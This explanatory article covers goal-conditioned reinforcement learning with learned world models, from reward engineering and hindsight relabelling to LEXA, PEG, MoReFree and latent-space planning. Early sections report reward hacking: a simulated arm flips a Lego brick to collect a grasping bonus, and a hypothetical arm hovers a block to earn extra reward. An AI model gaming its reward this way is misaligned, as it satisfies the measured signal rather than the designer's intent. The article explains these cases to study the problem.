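# Learning to reach goals with a learned world model instead of a hand-written reward

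## What does it mean to give an agent a goal instead of a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. Usually a person writes the rule that determines the reward, and the agent learns a single task from it. Another kind of agent works without that rule. Before it is given any task, it learns a world model, which predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. A person then sets it a task by showing it a goal image, a picture of the result they want. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, trace the practice of choosing actions with predictive models back to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the models by hand. Neural networks that learn such models from raw data are much more recent.

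### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem has few parts. The state $s$ is the situation at a given moment, and the action $a$ is what the agent does in it. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action from the state. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for each state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the return, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, write as

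$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the value used in the robot experiments, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 13% of the same reward now. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return, so it doesn't account for anything the reward function leaves out.

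For example, a robot arm might have to put a red block in a shallow tray on a table. The table also holds a blue block, and one fixed camera records the scene.

A designer might begin with a reward of 1 for every time step in which the red block is inside the tray's outline, seen from above. An arm that starts out moving at random will almost never get the block there, so the designer adds 0.25 for every step in which the block is more than 3 cm off the table, reasoning that the block can only be that high if the gripper is holding it. But holding the block in the air above the tray meets both conditions and gives a reward of 1.25 per step, while leaving it in the tray gives 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.98 and no time limit, the discounted return is 62.5 for holding the block there forever and 50 for putting it down, so an agent that has learned well will carry the block to the tray and keep holding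 it above the tray.

Once someone has seen this behaviour, the designer can easily fix it by giving the larger reward only when the block is below the tray's rim. The designer then trains the agent again and checks for other unexpected behaviour. This cycle of writing, testing and adjusting is called reward engineering. Both reward terms also need the block's coordinates, but a camera supplies only pixels. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) notes that reward engineering requires domain knowledge and access to object positions, takes time, and is prone to human error.

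### A brick turned upside down

The lifting bonus in this example is based on a real one. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, in episodes of 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the agent learned nothing about the full task, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore added rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. The agent received 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only a held brick could be that high.

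The assumption failed because the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which made the case well known, identifies the point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top after a flip. It also suggests that the reward grew with height. A clarification under the copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, corrects this. The bonus was a fixed amount for passing 3 cm, so the agent would have gained nothing extra by placing the brick upside down on its neighbour, which was harder.

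This kind of behaviour is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designer did not want. In a subtler case from the same experiments, an agent picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues got the agent to learn the whole task by adding reward terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on the stack. Hand-written rewards can therefore work, but designing them takes expertise and failed attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite this reward, which has five terms that must be balanced against one another, as their example of what they hoped to avoid.

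The fault lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm. The agent did what it was rewarded for, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm is more likely to find such a gap. They add that a fuller description of the stack would have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. People leave out such conditions because they never picture a brick any other way up. Shaping, which rewards partial progress, can also change which policy is best. It doesn't if the added rewards are potential-based, meaning roughly that the agent gains an amount when it moves to a more promising state and loses that amount when it moves back. A lifting bonus designed this way would give the arm no reason to hover.

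Reward hacking has persisted since the small networks of 2017. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them cases of reward hacking. They argue that large models trained on internet data still show the problem and can make it worse.

### The same task as a picture

To state the block task as a goal, the user puts the red block in the tray by hand, parks the arm, takes a photograph with the fixed camera and puts everything back. The photograph is the whole specification, so the user has no coordinates to specify or weights to balance. An image of the gripper holding the block in mid-air looks different from the goal photograph, but that helps only if the agent's own measure of similarity reflects the difference.

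An agent needs some machinery to act on a photograph. Maes and colleagues describe a world model as two components. An encoder $E$ turns an observation $o_t$, here a camera image, into a latent state $z_t$, a list of numbers that is usually far shorter than the list of pixels. A predictor $P$ takes a latent state and an action and computes the latent state that should follow. The goal image $o_g$ goes through the same encoder:

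$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad z_g = E(o_g).$$

Repeatedly applying the predictor to its own output gives a forecast many steps long without moving the real arm. Researchers call such a forecast "imagination."

A world model is not a policy. It predicts what would happen if the arm closed its gripper, and something else has to decide whether to close it. One option is a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(s,g)$, which takes the goal as a second input beside the current state, so that the same network can put the red block in the tray today and the blue one tomorrow. The agent can train this policy in advance, inside the world model if it likes. The other option is a planner, which searches at the time of use. It proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the world model, scores the outcome and improves its proposals. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*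 (2026) defines the score as a cost on the final predicted latent state, and in the simplest case this planning cost is a distance:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_{t+N} - z_g \rVert ,$$

where $N$ is the length of the plan.

### What "reward-free" leaves in

Researchers call such agents "reward-free", which is an overstatement. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the term in a typical way. Its training data consist of recorded images and the accompanying actions, with no reward labels. But its planner still ranks candidate plans by a number, the difference between the latent state each plan is predicted to reach and the latent state of the goal.

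Agents that learn a goal-conditioned policy come closer still to ordinary reinforcement learning. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained a policy from images without a manually specified reward. Their agent practised on goals that it drew from its own latent space, and at every step it paid itself

$$r(s,g) = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert ,$$

the negative distance between where it was and where it was trying to get. This is a reward function in every formal sense, and a standard algorithm maximised it. What "reward-free" rules out is a task reward, one that a person or the environment supplies. The agent computes an internal signal from the goal instead.

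A goal can be expressed as a reward, since any state $g$ yields a reward function that is 1 on arrival at $g$ and 0 everywhere else. Some authors use "goal" for any reward function, but here it means a state to reach. With a hand-written reward, the user or the user's engineer writes a new function for every task. When the agent takes goals instead, its builder writes one rule, used for every task, that turns a goal into a number, and the user supplies only $g$. The user is then responsible for an error in the photograph of the goal, but an error in the rule affects every task, and the user may have no way to see it.

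### Three jobs, of which a goal does one

A reward function such as the one for the tray does three jobs. It specifies the desired outcome, measures progress, and directs exploration, since early rewards draw the agent towards parts of the world where it can learn something useful. The reward for a block inside the tray's outline mainly specifies the outcome. The lifting bonus is there to measure progress and direct exploration, and it is the part that rewarded hovering.

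A goal image shows only where the red block should end up. It assigns no value to moving the block halfway there, and it provides no signal that would lead an arm that has never gripped anything to try gripping.

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how little an agent can learn from a reward that only marks whether it has reached the goal. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Although the target is fully specified, a row of 40 bits has more than a trillion states, so an agent flipping bits at random will almost certainly never see any reward but −1, which gives it nothing to learn from. In their tests, a standard deep-learning method, the Deep Q-Network, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. They argue that encouraging the agent to visit more varied states does not help, because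 the space is too big to search.

The textbook remedy is to reward progress, for example by penalising the agent according to its distance from the target. That solves the bit-flipping problem. But Hindsight Experience Replay reports that every distance-based reward tried on a simulated robot arm failed on all three tasks, which were pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it. The paper suggests two reasons: the shaped reward differs considerably from the actual success condition, and it punishes the clumsy first moves from which an agent might learn. Some of the agents learned not to touch the box at all. Because rewarding progress can discourage exploration in this way, there is reason to separate defining success, measuring progress and encouraging exploration. A goal only defines success, so the agent also needs a measure of distance, which it may learn, and a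 motive to explore, such as the search for surprising states that Mendonca and colleagues built into their agent.

### From tables to relabelled failures

The idea of naming the goal and dropping the reward goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets out the method, in which "the goal is explicitly named and there is no reinforcement function". The agent keeps a table of $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$ if it starts with action $a$. The entry is 0 if $s$ is already the goal, and otherwise

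$$DG(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g).$$

The result of a move does not depend on the agent's goal, so Kaelbling's agent could use each move to correct its estimates for every goal at once. When goals kept changing, it needed about a tenth as much data as conventional Q-learning. However, its table has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which is practical for squares on a grid but not for camera images. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the separate estimates with a single learned function $V(s,g)$ that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it could also direct an agent to goals in the fourth. They did not address what they called "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

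Hindsight experience replay, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017, lets an agent learn from failed attempts even when the reward shows only whether it reached the goal. It does this by treating the outcome of an attempt as if it had been the goal. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further right. Similarly, suppose the arm aims for the tray but drops the red block 10 cm to the left of it. The episode earns −1 at every step because the block never reaches the tray. The agent then stores the episode a second time with the goal changed to "red block 10 cm left of the tray", which makes it a successful example to learn from. As its failed attempts end in more varied places, the agent collects examples of reaching more varied goals.

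With relabelling, the Deep Q-Network solved the bit problem at up to 50 bits instead of 13. The simulated arm, which had learned none of its three tasks from the bare success signal, learned all of them almost perfectly. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after further training with noise in the position readings. Relabelling removed the need for shaping, but a person still had to write the test of success, which compared the object's coordinates with a target and allowed a fixed margin of error. A year later, Nair and colleagues used a learned latent space to replace the coordinates with pictures.

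In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call relabelling ubiquitous for goals with a simple success-or-failure signal. Their method returns to Kaelbling's approach of updating every goal from every move, using a neural network that outputs estimates for all goals together. On a computer game with 512 goals, it ran 34% slower than training on one goal at a time, while relabelling each move 512 times was 264 times slower than their method.

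## How can an agent teach itself to reach goals inside a learned world model?

Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from whatever it happens to bring about, but a robot arm that has never gripped a block has no examples of gripping to relabel. An agent without a task reward therefore has to discover situations that somebody might want, and learn to reach them reliably, before anyone shows it a goal image. Mendonca and colleagues' agent, Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), has a separate policy for each job. The explorer looks for unfamiliar situations, and the achiever practises getting back to them. Both policies learn inside a single world model.

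### A world model with a memory

LEXA sees only camera images, and a single image can hide a good deal, such as how fast a block is sliding. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, which carries an estimate of the situation forward from one moment to the next. The latent state $z_t$ has a deterministic part, which serves as a memory, and a random part, which the model draws from a Gaussian distribution. The model has four components:

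$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder:} \quad & e_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t) \\
\text{posterior:} \quad & q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, e_t) \\
\text{dynamics:} \quad & p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{decoder:} \quad & p(o_t \mid z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The posterior estimates the current latent state with the help of the new image $o_t$. The dynamics network has to estimate the same state without the image, from the previous state and the action alone. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, a standard objective for models with hidden variables. For a model of this kind, that means minimising

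$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, e_t) \,\big\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\big] \Big).$$

The first term is large when the decoder cannot reconstruct the image from the latent state, so reducing it makes the latent state keep what the camera saw. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast of the latent state is from the estimate made using the image, and reducing it teaches the dynamics network to predict. After training, the agent can imagine sequences of latent states with a small fraction of the computation needed to predict images.

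### Exploring by disagreement

The explorer needs a reward, which the agent computes for itself. Alongside the world model, LEXA trains an ensemble of $K$ small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state from the current one. They start from different random weights, so their answers differ most in situations that are missing from their training data. The explorer's reward is the variance of these predictions, averaged over the $N$ numbers that the networks predict:

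$$r^e(z_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \operatorname{Var}_{k}\big[f(z_t;\theta_k)\big]_n .$$

Suppose there were only two such numbers and five networks. When the arm is moving through empty air, as it has thousands of times, the networks predict 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 for the first number and 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 for the second. Each set has a variance of 0.00005 (dividing by $K-1$), so the reward, which is the average of the two variances, is also 0.00005. Then the gripper happens to close around the red block for the first time. The networks now predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 for the first number, with a variance of 0.095, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the second, with a variance of 0.025. The reward is 0.06, which is 1,200 times the reward in empty air.

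So the explorer learns to grip blocks. But every grip adds training data, and after a few dozen grips the predictions for the first number might be 0.68, 0.70, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70. If the predictions for the second number also agree this closely, the reward has fallen to about 0.0002, and the explorer gets more reward by lifting the block or dropping it somewhere. Unlike the designer's lifting bonus in the tray example, this reward fades as the agent learns what lifting does.

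Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) had already built an explorer of this kind in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses an ensemble of five networks. Earlier curiosity-driven agents measured novelty only after acting, so their reward drew them back to places that were no longer new. Plan2Explore trains its explorer on imagined sequences, so it can deliberately seek out states the agent has never visited, several steps beyond the recorded data, where the networks' predictions may disagree. A version limited to one step past the recorded data did worse.

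Plan2Explore controlled simulated robots from images of 64 by 64 pixels and explored without any reward. Sekar and colleagues then gave it a reward function, and it trained a policy for that reward inside its world model, without acting in the environment again. On many of the 20 tasks it came close to Dreamer, the agent it was built on, which had received the reward throughout. On one task, making a one-legged robot hop, it did better than Dreamer. The researchers also compared the two agents on a simulated cheetah. Dreamer had gathered all its data while learning to run forward, and its world model was of little use for running backward or for flipping forward or backward. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks, but someone still had to write a reward function for each. LEXA kept the explorer and replaced the reward function with a goal image.

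### Why noise traps simple curiosity

A simpler way to encourage curiosity is to reward the agent whenever its world model predicts wrongly. This works until the agent finds something unpredictable. Suppose a lamp flickers at random in view of the camera, and one latent number is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A network that minimises squared error will learn to predict 0.5. That prediction is wrong by 0.5 on every frame, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Because the error keeps producing reward, the agent could watch the lamp forever.

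An ensemble that has seen enough flickers might predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. All five predictions are wrong on every frame, but they nearly agree, with a variance of 0.00015. The lamp attracts the explorer at first, while each network has seen only a few flickers and their averages still differ, but the attraction fades.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) made this argument and tested it in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. In the simplest test, the agent saw a handwritten 0 or 1. A 0 always led to another picture of a 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After long training, the reward for prediction error was still high for the 1s, whereas the reward for disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both digits. They also put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The two rewards worked about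 equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better with it. Pathak and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck even when nothing is random. The motion of a bunch of keys isn't random, but it is so hard to predict that a robot arm could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else on the table.

A real robot arm trained with this method touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm that learned from prediction error. Disagreement alone doesn't explain that gap, because the arm also used a more direct training method, which adjusts the policy by following the gradient of the disagreement itself.

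Information theory gives a reason to expect this behaviour. Let $w$ stand for the parameters of the best possible model and $e_{t+1}$ for the encoded next image. The information that an action should yield about $w$ is

$$I(w; e_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = H(e_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - H(e_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, w).$$

The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the best model. Sekar and colleagues assume the same fixed amount of noise for every network in the ensemble, so the second entropy is constant and the agent gains the most information where the networks' predictions differ most. The first entropy has no simple formula, so they use the variance of the predictions instead. Disagreement is therefore an approximate measure of how much the agent can still learn, whether or not anyone will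 ever want what it learns.

### Practising in imagination

The achiever is a goal-conditioned policy. LEXA picks its practice goals at random from the replay buffer, which stores everything the agent has seen and grows as the explorer adds to it. In each imagined sequence, the achiever starts from a recorded state, acts for a limited number of steps, and earns a reward for being close to the goal. LEXA measures closeness either by comparing latent states directly or by predicting how many steps remain. A learned value function estimates the reward the achiever would earn after the imagined sequence ends.

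Training repeats the following steps:

1. Train the world model and the ensemble on the replay buffer.
2. Train the explorer in imagination to maximise disagreement.
3. Train the achiever in imagination to reach images from the replay buffer.
4. Run the explorer in the real environment and store what it sees.
5. Run the achiever in the real environment towards a stored image, and store that too.

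The explorer and the achiever each run half of the real episodes. The achiever needs real episodes because the world model may be wrong along the routes the achiever tends to take, and real attempts provide the data to correct the model. After training, a user supplies a goal image and the achiever acts on it straight away.

Relabelling and imagination both let an agent use one experience for many goals. But an earlier, less skilled policy chose the actions in a relabelled episode, so the agent needs an off-policy learning method, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not take. In imagination, the current achiever chooses the actions, which Mendonca and colleagues argue makes training simpler and can make it more stable.

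When the arm drops the red block beside the tray, relabelling turns the episode into one good example of a different task, putting the block beside the tray. LEXA can instead use its world model to simulate new attempts by the achiever to reach the tray, starting from the moment before the drop, as many times as computing power allows. These simulated attempts are only as accurate as the world model, whereas the relabelled episode really happened.

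### How well LEXA did

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on simulated robots in four domains. In the kitchen, an arm had to move things such as a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet door, sometimes two in one task. In the bins domain, an arm moved two blocks between two bins. In the other two, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker had to take up poses such as lying down or balancing. The paper reports 40 goal images, but its appendix lists 44 tasks. LEXA had two variants, one for each measure of closeness, and the table gives the better one for each domain.

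| Domain | LEXA, better variant | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 37.50% | 0.23% (Skew-Fit) |
| Bins | 69.44% | 35.42% (DDL) |
| Four-legged robot | 56.11% | 22.50% (DDL) |
| Walker | 73.06% | 40.00% (DDL) |

Skew-Fit learns by relabelling, without a world model, and explores by practising on goals that resemble rare images from its past. Like one variant of LEXA, dynamical distance learning (DDL) predicts how many steps remain to a goal, but it has no separate explorer. The table makes LEXA look slightly better than it is, since no single variant won everywhere. The variant that counts steps was better in the kitchen and the bins, but on the walker it reached 36.72%, slightly less than DDL.

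The kitchen result is still the most striking because earlier methods could do almost nothing there. The test was also strict, since the robot had to put the right object in the right place without disturbing anything else. LEXA made progress on four of the six single-object tasks and on some that combined two objects, although more than 60% of its attempts failed.

When the researchers removed the explorer in the bins domain, the agent no longer discovered the more interesting tasks. But good exploration wasn't enough, because two earlier methods given the same explorer still scored 0% in the kitchen. One of them, goal-conditioned supervised learning, imitates whichever recorded actions once led to an image like the goal. It scored 7.94% in the bins, where both variants of LEXA passed 45%. Since it had the same kind of explorer, the gap suggests that LEXA's achiever learns more effectively,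 though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice in imagination from the other differences between the two methods.

### Which goals are worth practising?

LEXA picks its practice goals at random, which later work found inefficient. In *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), LEXA did worse on the paper's tasks than a version that used all its real episodes for exploration and none for practice with the achiever. A random goal is usually somewhere familiar, so trying to reach it yields little new data.

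Their alternative, PEG, divides every episode in two. The achiever first heads for a goal, and the explorer takes over from wherever the achiever ends up. PEG chooses the goal $g$ that makes the second half most informative:

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[V^E(s_T)\big],$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the achiever finishes when told to reach $g$, and $V^E$ is the total disagreement that the explorer can expect to collect from there, with later rewards discounted. To find a good goal, the agent proposes many candidates, runs the achiever towards each of them inside the world model, scores the end points and improves its proposals.

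PEG scores each goal by where the achiever would actually finish, which may not be the goal itself. An unskilled agent sent to the far corner of a maze may wander back to a passage it already knows, so PEG can predict this and choose a different goal. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, PEG sometimes chose a goal inside a wall, which the ant could never reach, but trying to reach it took the ant somewhere useful. Halfway through training, PEG had recorded about 68,000 states in the furthest part of the maze, compared with about 3,000 for the next best method.

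The hardest task was to build a tower of three blocks with a robot arm. PEG succeeded in about 30% of attempts, while every other method stayed close to zero. However, the agent received 14 numbers describing the gripper and the positions of the blocks, so it did not have to locate the blocks in images.

*Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (Duan, Mao and Zhu, 2024) addresses a different gap in the data. An agent that practises stacking records many transitions from scattered blocks to a tower but few in the other direction, so its world model predicts unstacking badly. The paper's method, MUN, sends the agent to one stored state and then to another, so that it records movement in both directions. MUN chooses states at which the agent's actions differed most from one another, because the researchers reasoned that closing the gripper, lifting and letting go mark the important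 stages of a task. Choosing states at regular intervals worked less well, especially for stacking.

MUN has no explorer and no ensemble. It stacked three blocks in over 95% of attempts, while the other methods in the comparison, including a version of PEG, reached about 60%. LEXA needed its explorer, but MUN had information about its goals that LEXA lacked. Duan and colleagues let all their agents practise on goals drawn from the environment's own distribution, so the agents spent part of their training trying to build towers. For the same reason, MUN's 95% is not comparable with the 30% that PEG achieved in its own paper. MUN shows that an agent can do without a separate explorer if it has some idea of what people will ask for.

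### Practice without someone to tidy up

In most of these experiments the simulator puts everything back after each episode, but in a real workshop a person has to do that or build something that does. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) mention a project in which a robot hand learned to rotate balls. That project's researchers had to place a funnel under the hand to catch dropped balls and use a second robot arm to return them.

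Yang and colleagues first adapted PEG to train with almost no resets. It did well, but it spread its time evenly over the whole space, much of which was irrelevant to the task. Blocks also ended up in corners and against walls, where they could stay for a long time. Their own agent, MoReFree, spends a fifth of its practice going back and forth between the final test's starting states and its goals. This teaches it to reset the scene itself, for example by carrying a block from a corner back to the middle of the table. It spends the rest of its practice exploring as PEG does. Its achiever practises goals in imagination in the same proportions.

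MoReFree and the adapted PEG both beat earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks, even though some of those methods had rewards or human demonstrations to learn from. On the three hardest tasks, MoReFree outperformed the adapted PEG by 45%, 13% and 36%. Both agents struggled to close a door. Yang and colleagues suspect that the door's movements are harder to learn than a policy for closing it, which would put an agent that must first learn a world model at a disadvantage.

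MoReFree is given the test goals in advance, as MUN is in part. Performance dropped when the researchers removed that information from either its real or its imagined practice. It also dropped when the achiever practised only on test goals and starting states and never on exploratory goals, although the explorer still took over after each attempt. Hu and colleagues had already warned that when there are very many possible goals, an agent that explores without guidance is unlikely to succeed in reasonable time and may need some information about its future tasks.

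### Hints from people

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 give the agent such information. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) keeps LEXA's explorer and achiever but changes the explorer's reward. A third of that reward now comes from disagreement, and the rest comes from learned models that reward the explorer for approaching relevant objects and for lifting them. This brings back the lifting bonus, but it is less dangerous in the explorer's reward. If the explorer learns to hover with a block in the gripper, the agent wastes practice time and collects repetitive data, but the achiever is still rewarded only for reaching goals.

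The same work describes ALAN, a successor to LEXA that learned on a real robot. ALAN's explorer tries to change the scene as much as it can, not counting the robot's own movement, and ALAN uses an object detector to place the gripper near an object at the start. Both methods keep the robot from spending hours on motions that touch nothing.

Practice goals can also come from people. Cago, the agent in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), picks its goals from the intermediate states of human demonstrations, based on what it can already do. Otherwise it trains much like LEXA. Its policy practises in imagination, starting from states that either the demonstrator or the agent has visited, and gets a higher reward the fewer steps it has left to the goal. From the demonstrations, the agent can learn which of the many reachable situations lie on the way to something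 useful, which it cannot learn from disagreement.

A world model gives an agent somewhere to practise, but the agent also needs a measure of success, such as a reward function. The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) learns entirely inside its world model, without acting in the real environment. It still maximises the output of a reward model, which is learned from data with recorded rewards.

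More recent systems use the world model in other ways. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) uses it to turn video without action labels into training data. Video of a journey shows what a camera saw but not which commands would drive a robot along the same route. The researchers take pairs of frames from the video, treat the later frame as the goal, and use the world model to score candidate action sequences by how well they fit the pair. A navigation policy then learns to produce the sequences that lead to the goal, though it inherits any mistakes in the world model's scoring. In *BeJEPA*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) work with humanoid robots, whose goals combine a position, a heading and a whole-body posture. Their system learns the physical effects of actions and longer-term behaviour in one shared latent space, without supervision,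 and uses its predictions to refine the robot's actions as it moves.

### Imagining the way to the goal

*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) differs most from LEXA's design. Its world model takes the current camera view and the goal image and generates images of the stages in between, rather than predicting the results of particular actions. A second network turns these images into movements. The images are closely spaced for the next few moments and sparse further ahead, so that the robot can correct small errors without losing track of the goal. Zhou and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that integrated a world model into goal-conditioned policy learning, but LEXA had already done so.

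The researchers trained the system by imitation on a large set of demonstrations and tested it on a real robot. The robot wrote English words on a whiteboard with a success rate of 93% for words from its training data and 90% for new ones, compared with 58% and 30% for the best competing method. The spacing of the imagined pictures mattered most for long words. With new words of seven letters or more, the robot succeeded in 88% of attempts, but it never succeeded when the researchers replaced the spacing scheme with action sequences of fixed length. Arranging desserts on a plate was harder, with a success rate of 75% in familiar settings and 48% with new desserts, new plates and distracting objects.

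Zhou and colleagues then use hindsight relabelling again so that the robot can keep learning by itself. After a batch of attempts, the robot relabels them and trains a small set of additional parameters to reproduce the actions it took. Its success rate on an insertion task rose from 0.30 to 0.90. In simulation, even training on failed attempts alone clearly improved performance. The robot needed no reward, although a person sometimes had to reset the scene.

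This works only if the robot's first attempts already achieve something. Zhou and colleagues say that their method cannot teach entirely new skills, such as closing a zip when the robot has no related experience. LEXA used an explorer to find new experience, but this method relies on demonstrations, so the robot cannot search for relevant experience that the demonstrations lack.

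## Can an agent plan its way to a goal image without first learning a policy?

LEXA trains its achiever, a goal-reaching policy, before a user gives it a goal. An agent with a good enough world model can skip this training and plan instead. When a user supplies a goal image, the agent searches for actions that the world model predicts will reach the goal, carries out the first part of the plan, and searches again. Each search takes computing time, and the robot has to wait while it runs.

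### Searching for a plan

The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest planning cost, here the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's. There are far too many sequences to try them all. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which starts from random guesses and improves them in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.
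2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its planning cost.
3. Keep the few sequences with the lowest costs, the "elites".
4. Set the mean and spread of the Gaussian to those of the elites, and draw again.

After the last round, the planner returns the mean.

Suppose the arm already holds the red block, 15 cm to the left of the tray. The latent state is a single number, the block's position in units of 5 cm, so the block is at 0 and the goal is at 3. A plan has two actions, both sideways movements, and the world model has learned to add them together. The planner samples six plans, drawing each action from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

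| Plan | First action | Second action | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 13.69 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 12.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| E | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 12.96 |
| F | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.56 |

The planner keeps B, D and F. Their first actions average 1.0 and their second actions 0.6, with standard deviations of about 0.56 and 0.46. The next round therefore samples around a plan that ends at 1.6 instead of 0. A plan such as (1.6, 1.1), which ends at 2.7 and has a cost of 0.09, is about eight times as likely to be sampled as in the first round. A few more rounds bring the mean close to the goal.

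The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) draws 300 action sequences per round, keeps 30, and runs for up to 30 rounds. Each sequence has five steps in the world model, and each step stands for five actions in the environment, so planning 25 actions can take up to 45,000 predictions.

The agent carries out some or all of this short plan, then takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the block slips 2 cm in the gripper, the next plan starts from the block's new position. Replanning more often corrects errors sooner but takes more computation. LeWorldModel's planner carries out all 25 actions before replanning, while some robot systems replan after every action.

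The cross-entropy method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and it works less well as the number of action variables grows. A planner can instead improve its plan by following the gradient of the planning objective through the world model. Maes and colleagues compared the two approaches on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The cross-entropy method succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 84% for gradient-based planning with Adam and 26% with plain stochastic gradient descent.

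### Predicting without drawing pictures

LEXA's world model learns by reconstructing images, so it has a reason to record everything the camera sees, whether or not it matters for control. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of a model that has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, leaves out the decoder. The model predicts only the next latent state, and training reduces the error

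$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

If the encoder is still learning, it can bring this error to zero by producing the same list of numbers for every image, which the predictor then learns to repeat. Researchers call this failure "collapse". A collapsed model is useless for planning because the goal image also gets those same numbers, so every plan appears to reach the goal. A decoder would prevent collapse, since it could not reconstruct different images from identical latent states.

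Collapse happens in practice. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on Push-T without its safeguard against collapse. A linear formula using the model's latent states then explained none of the variation in the objects' positions.

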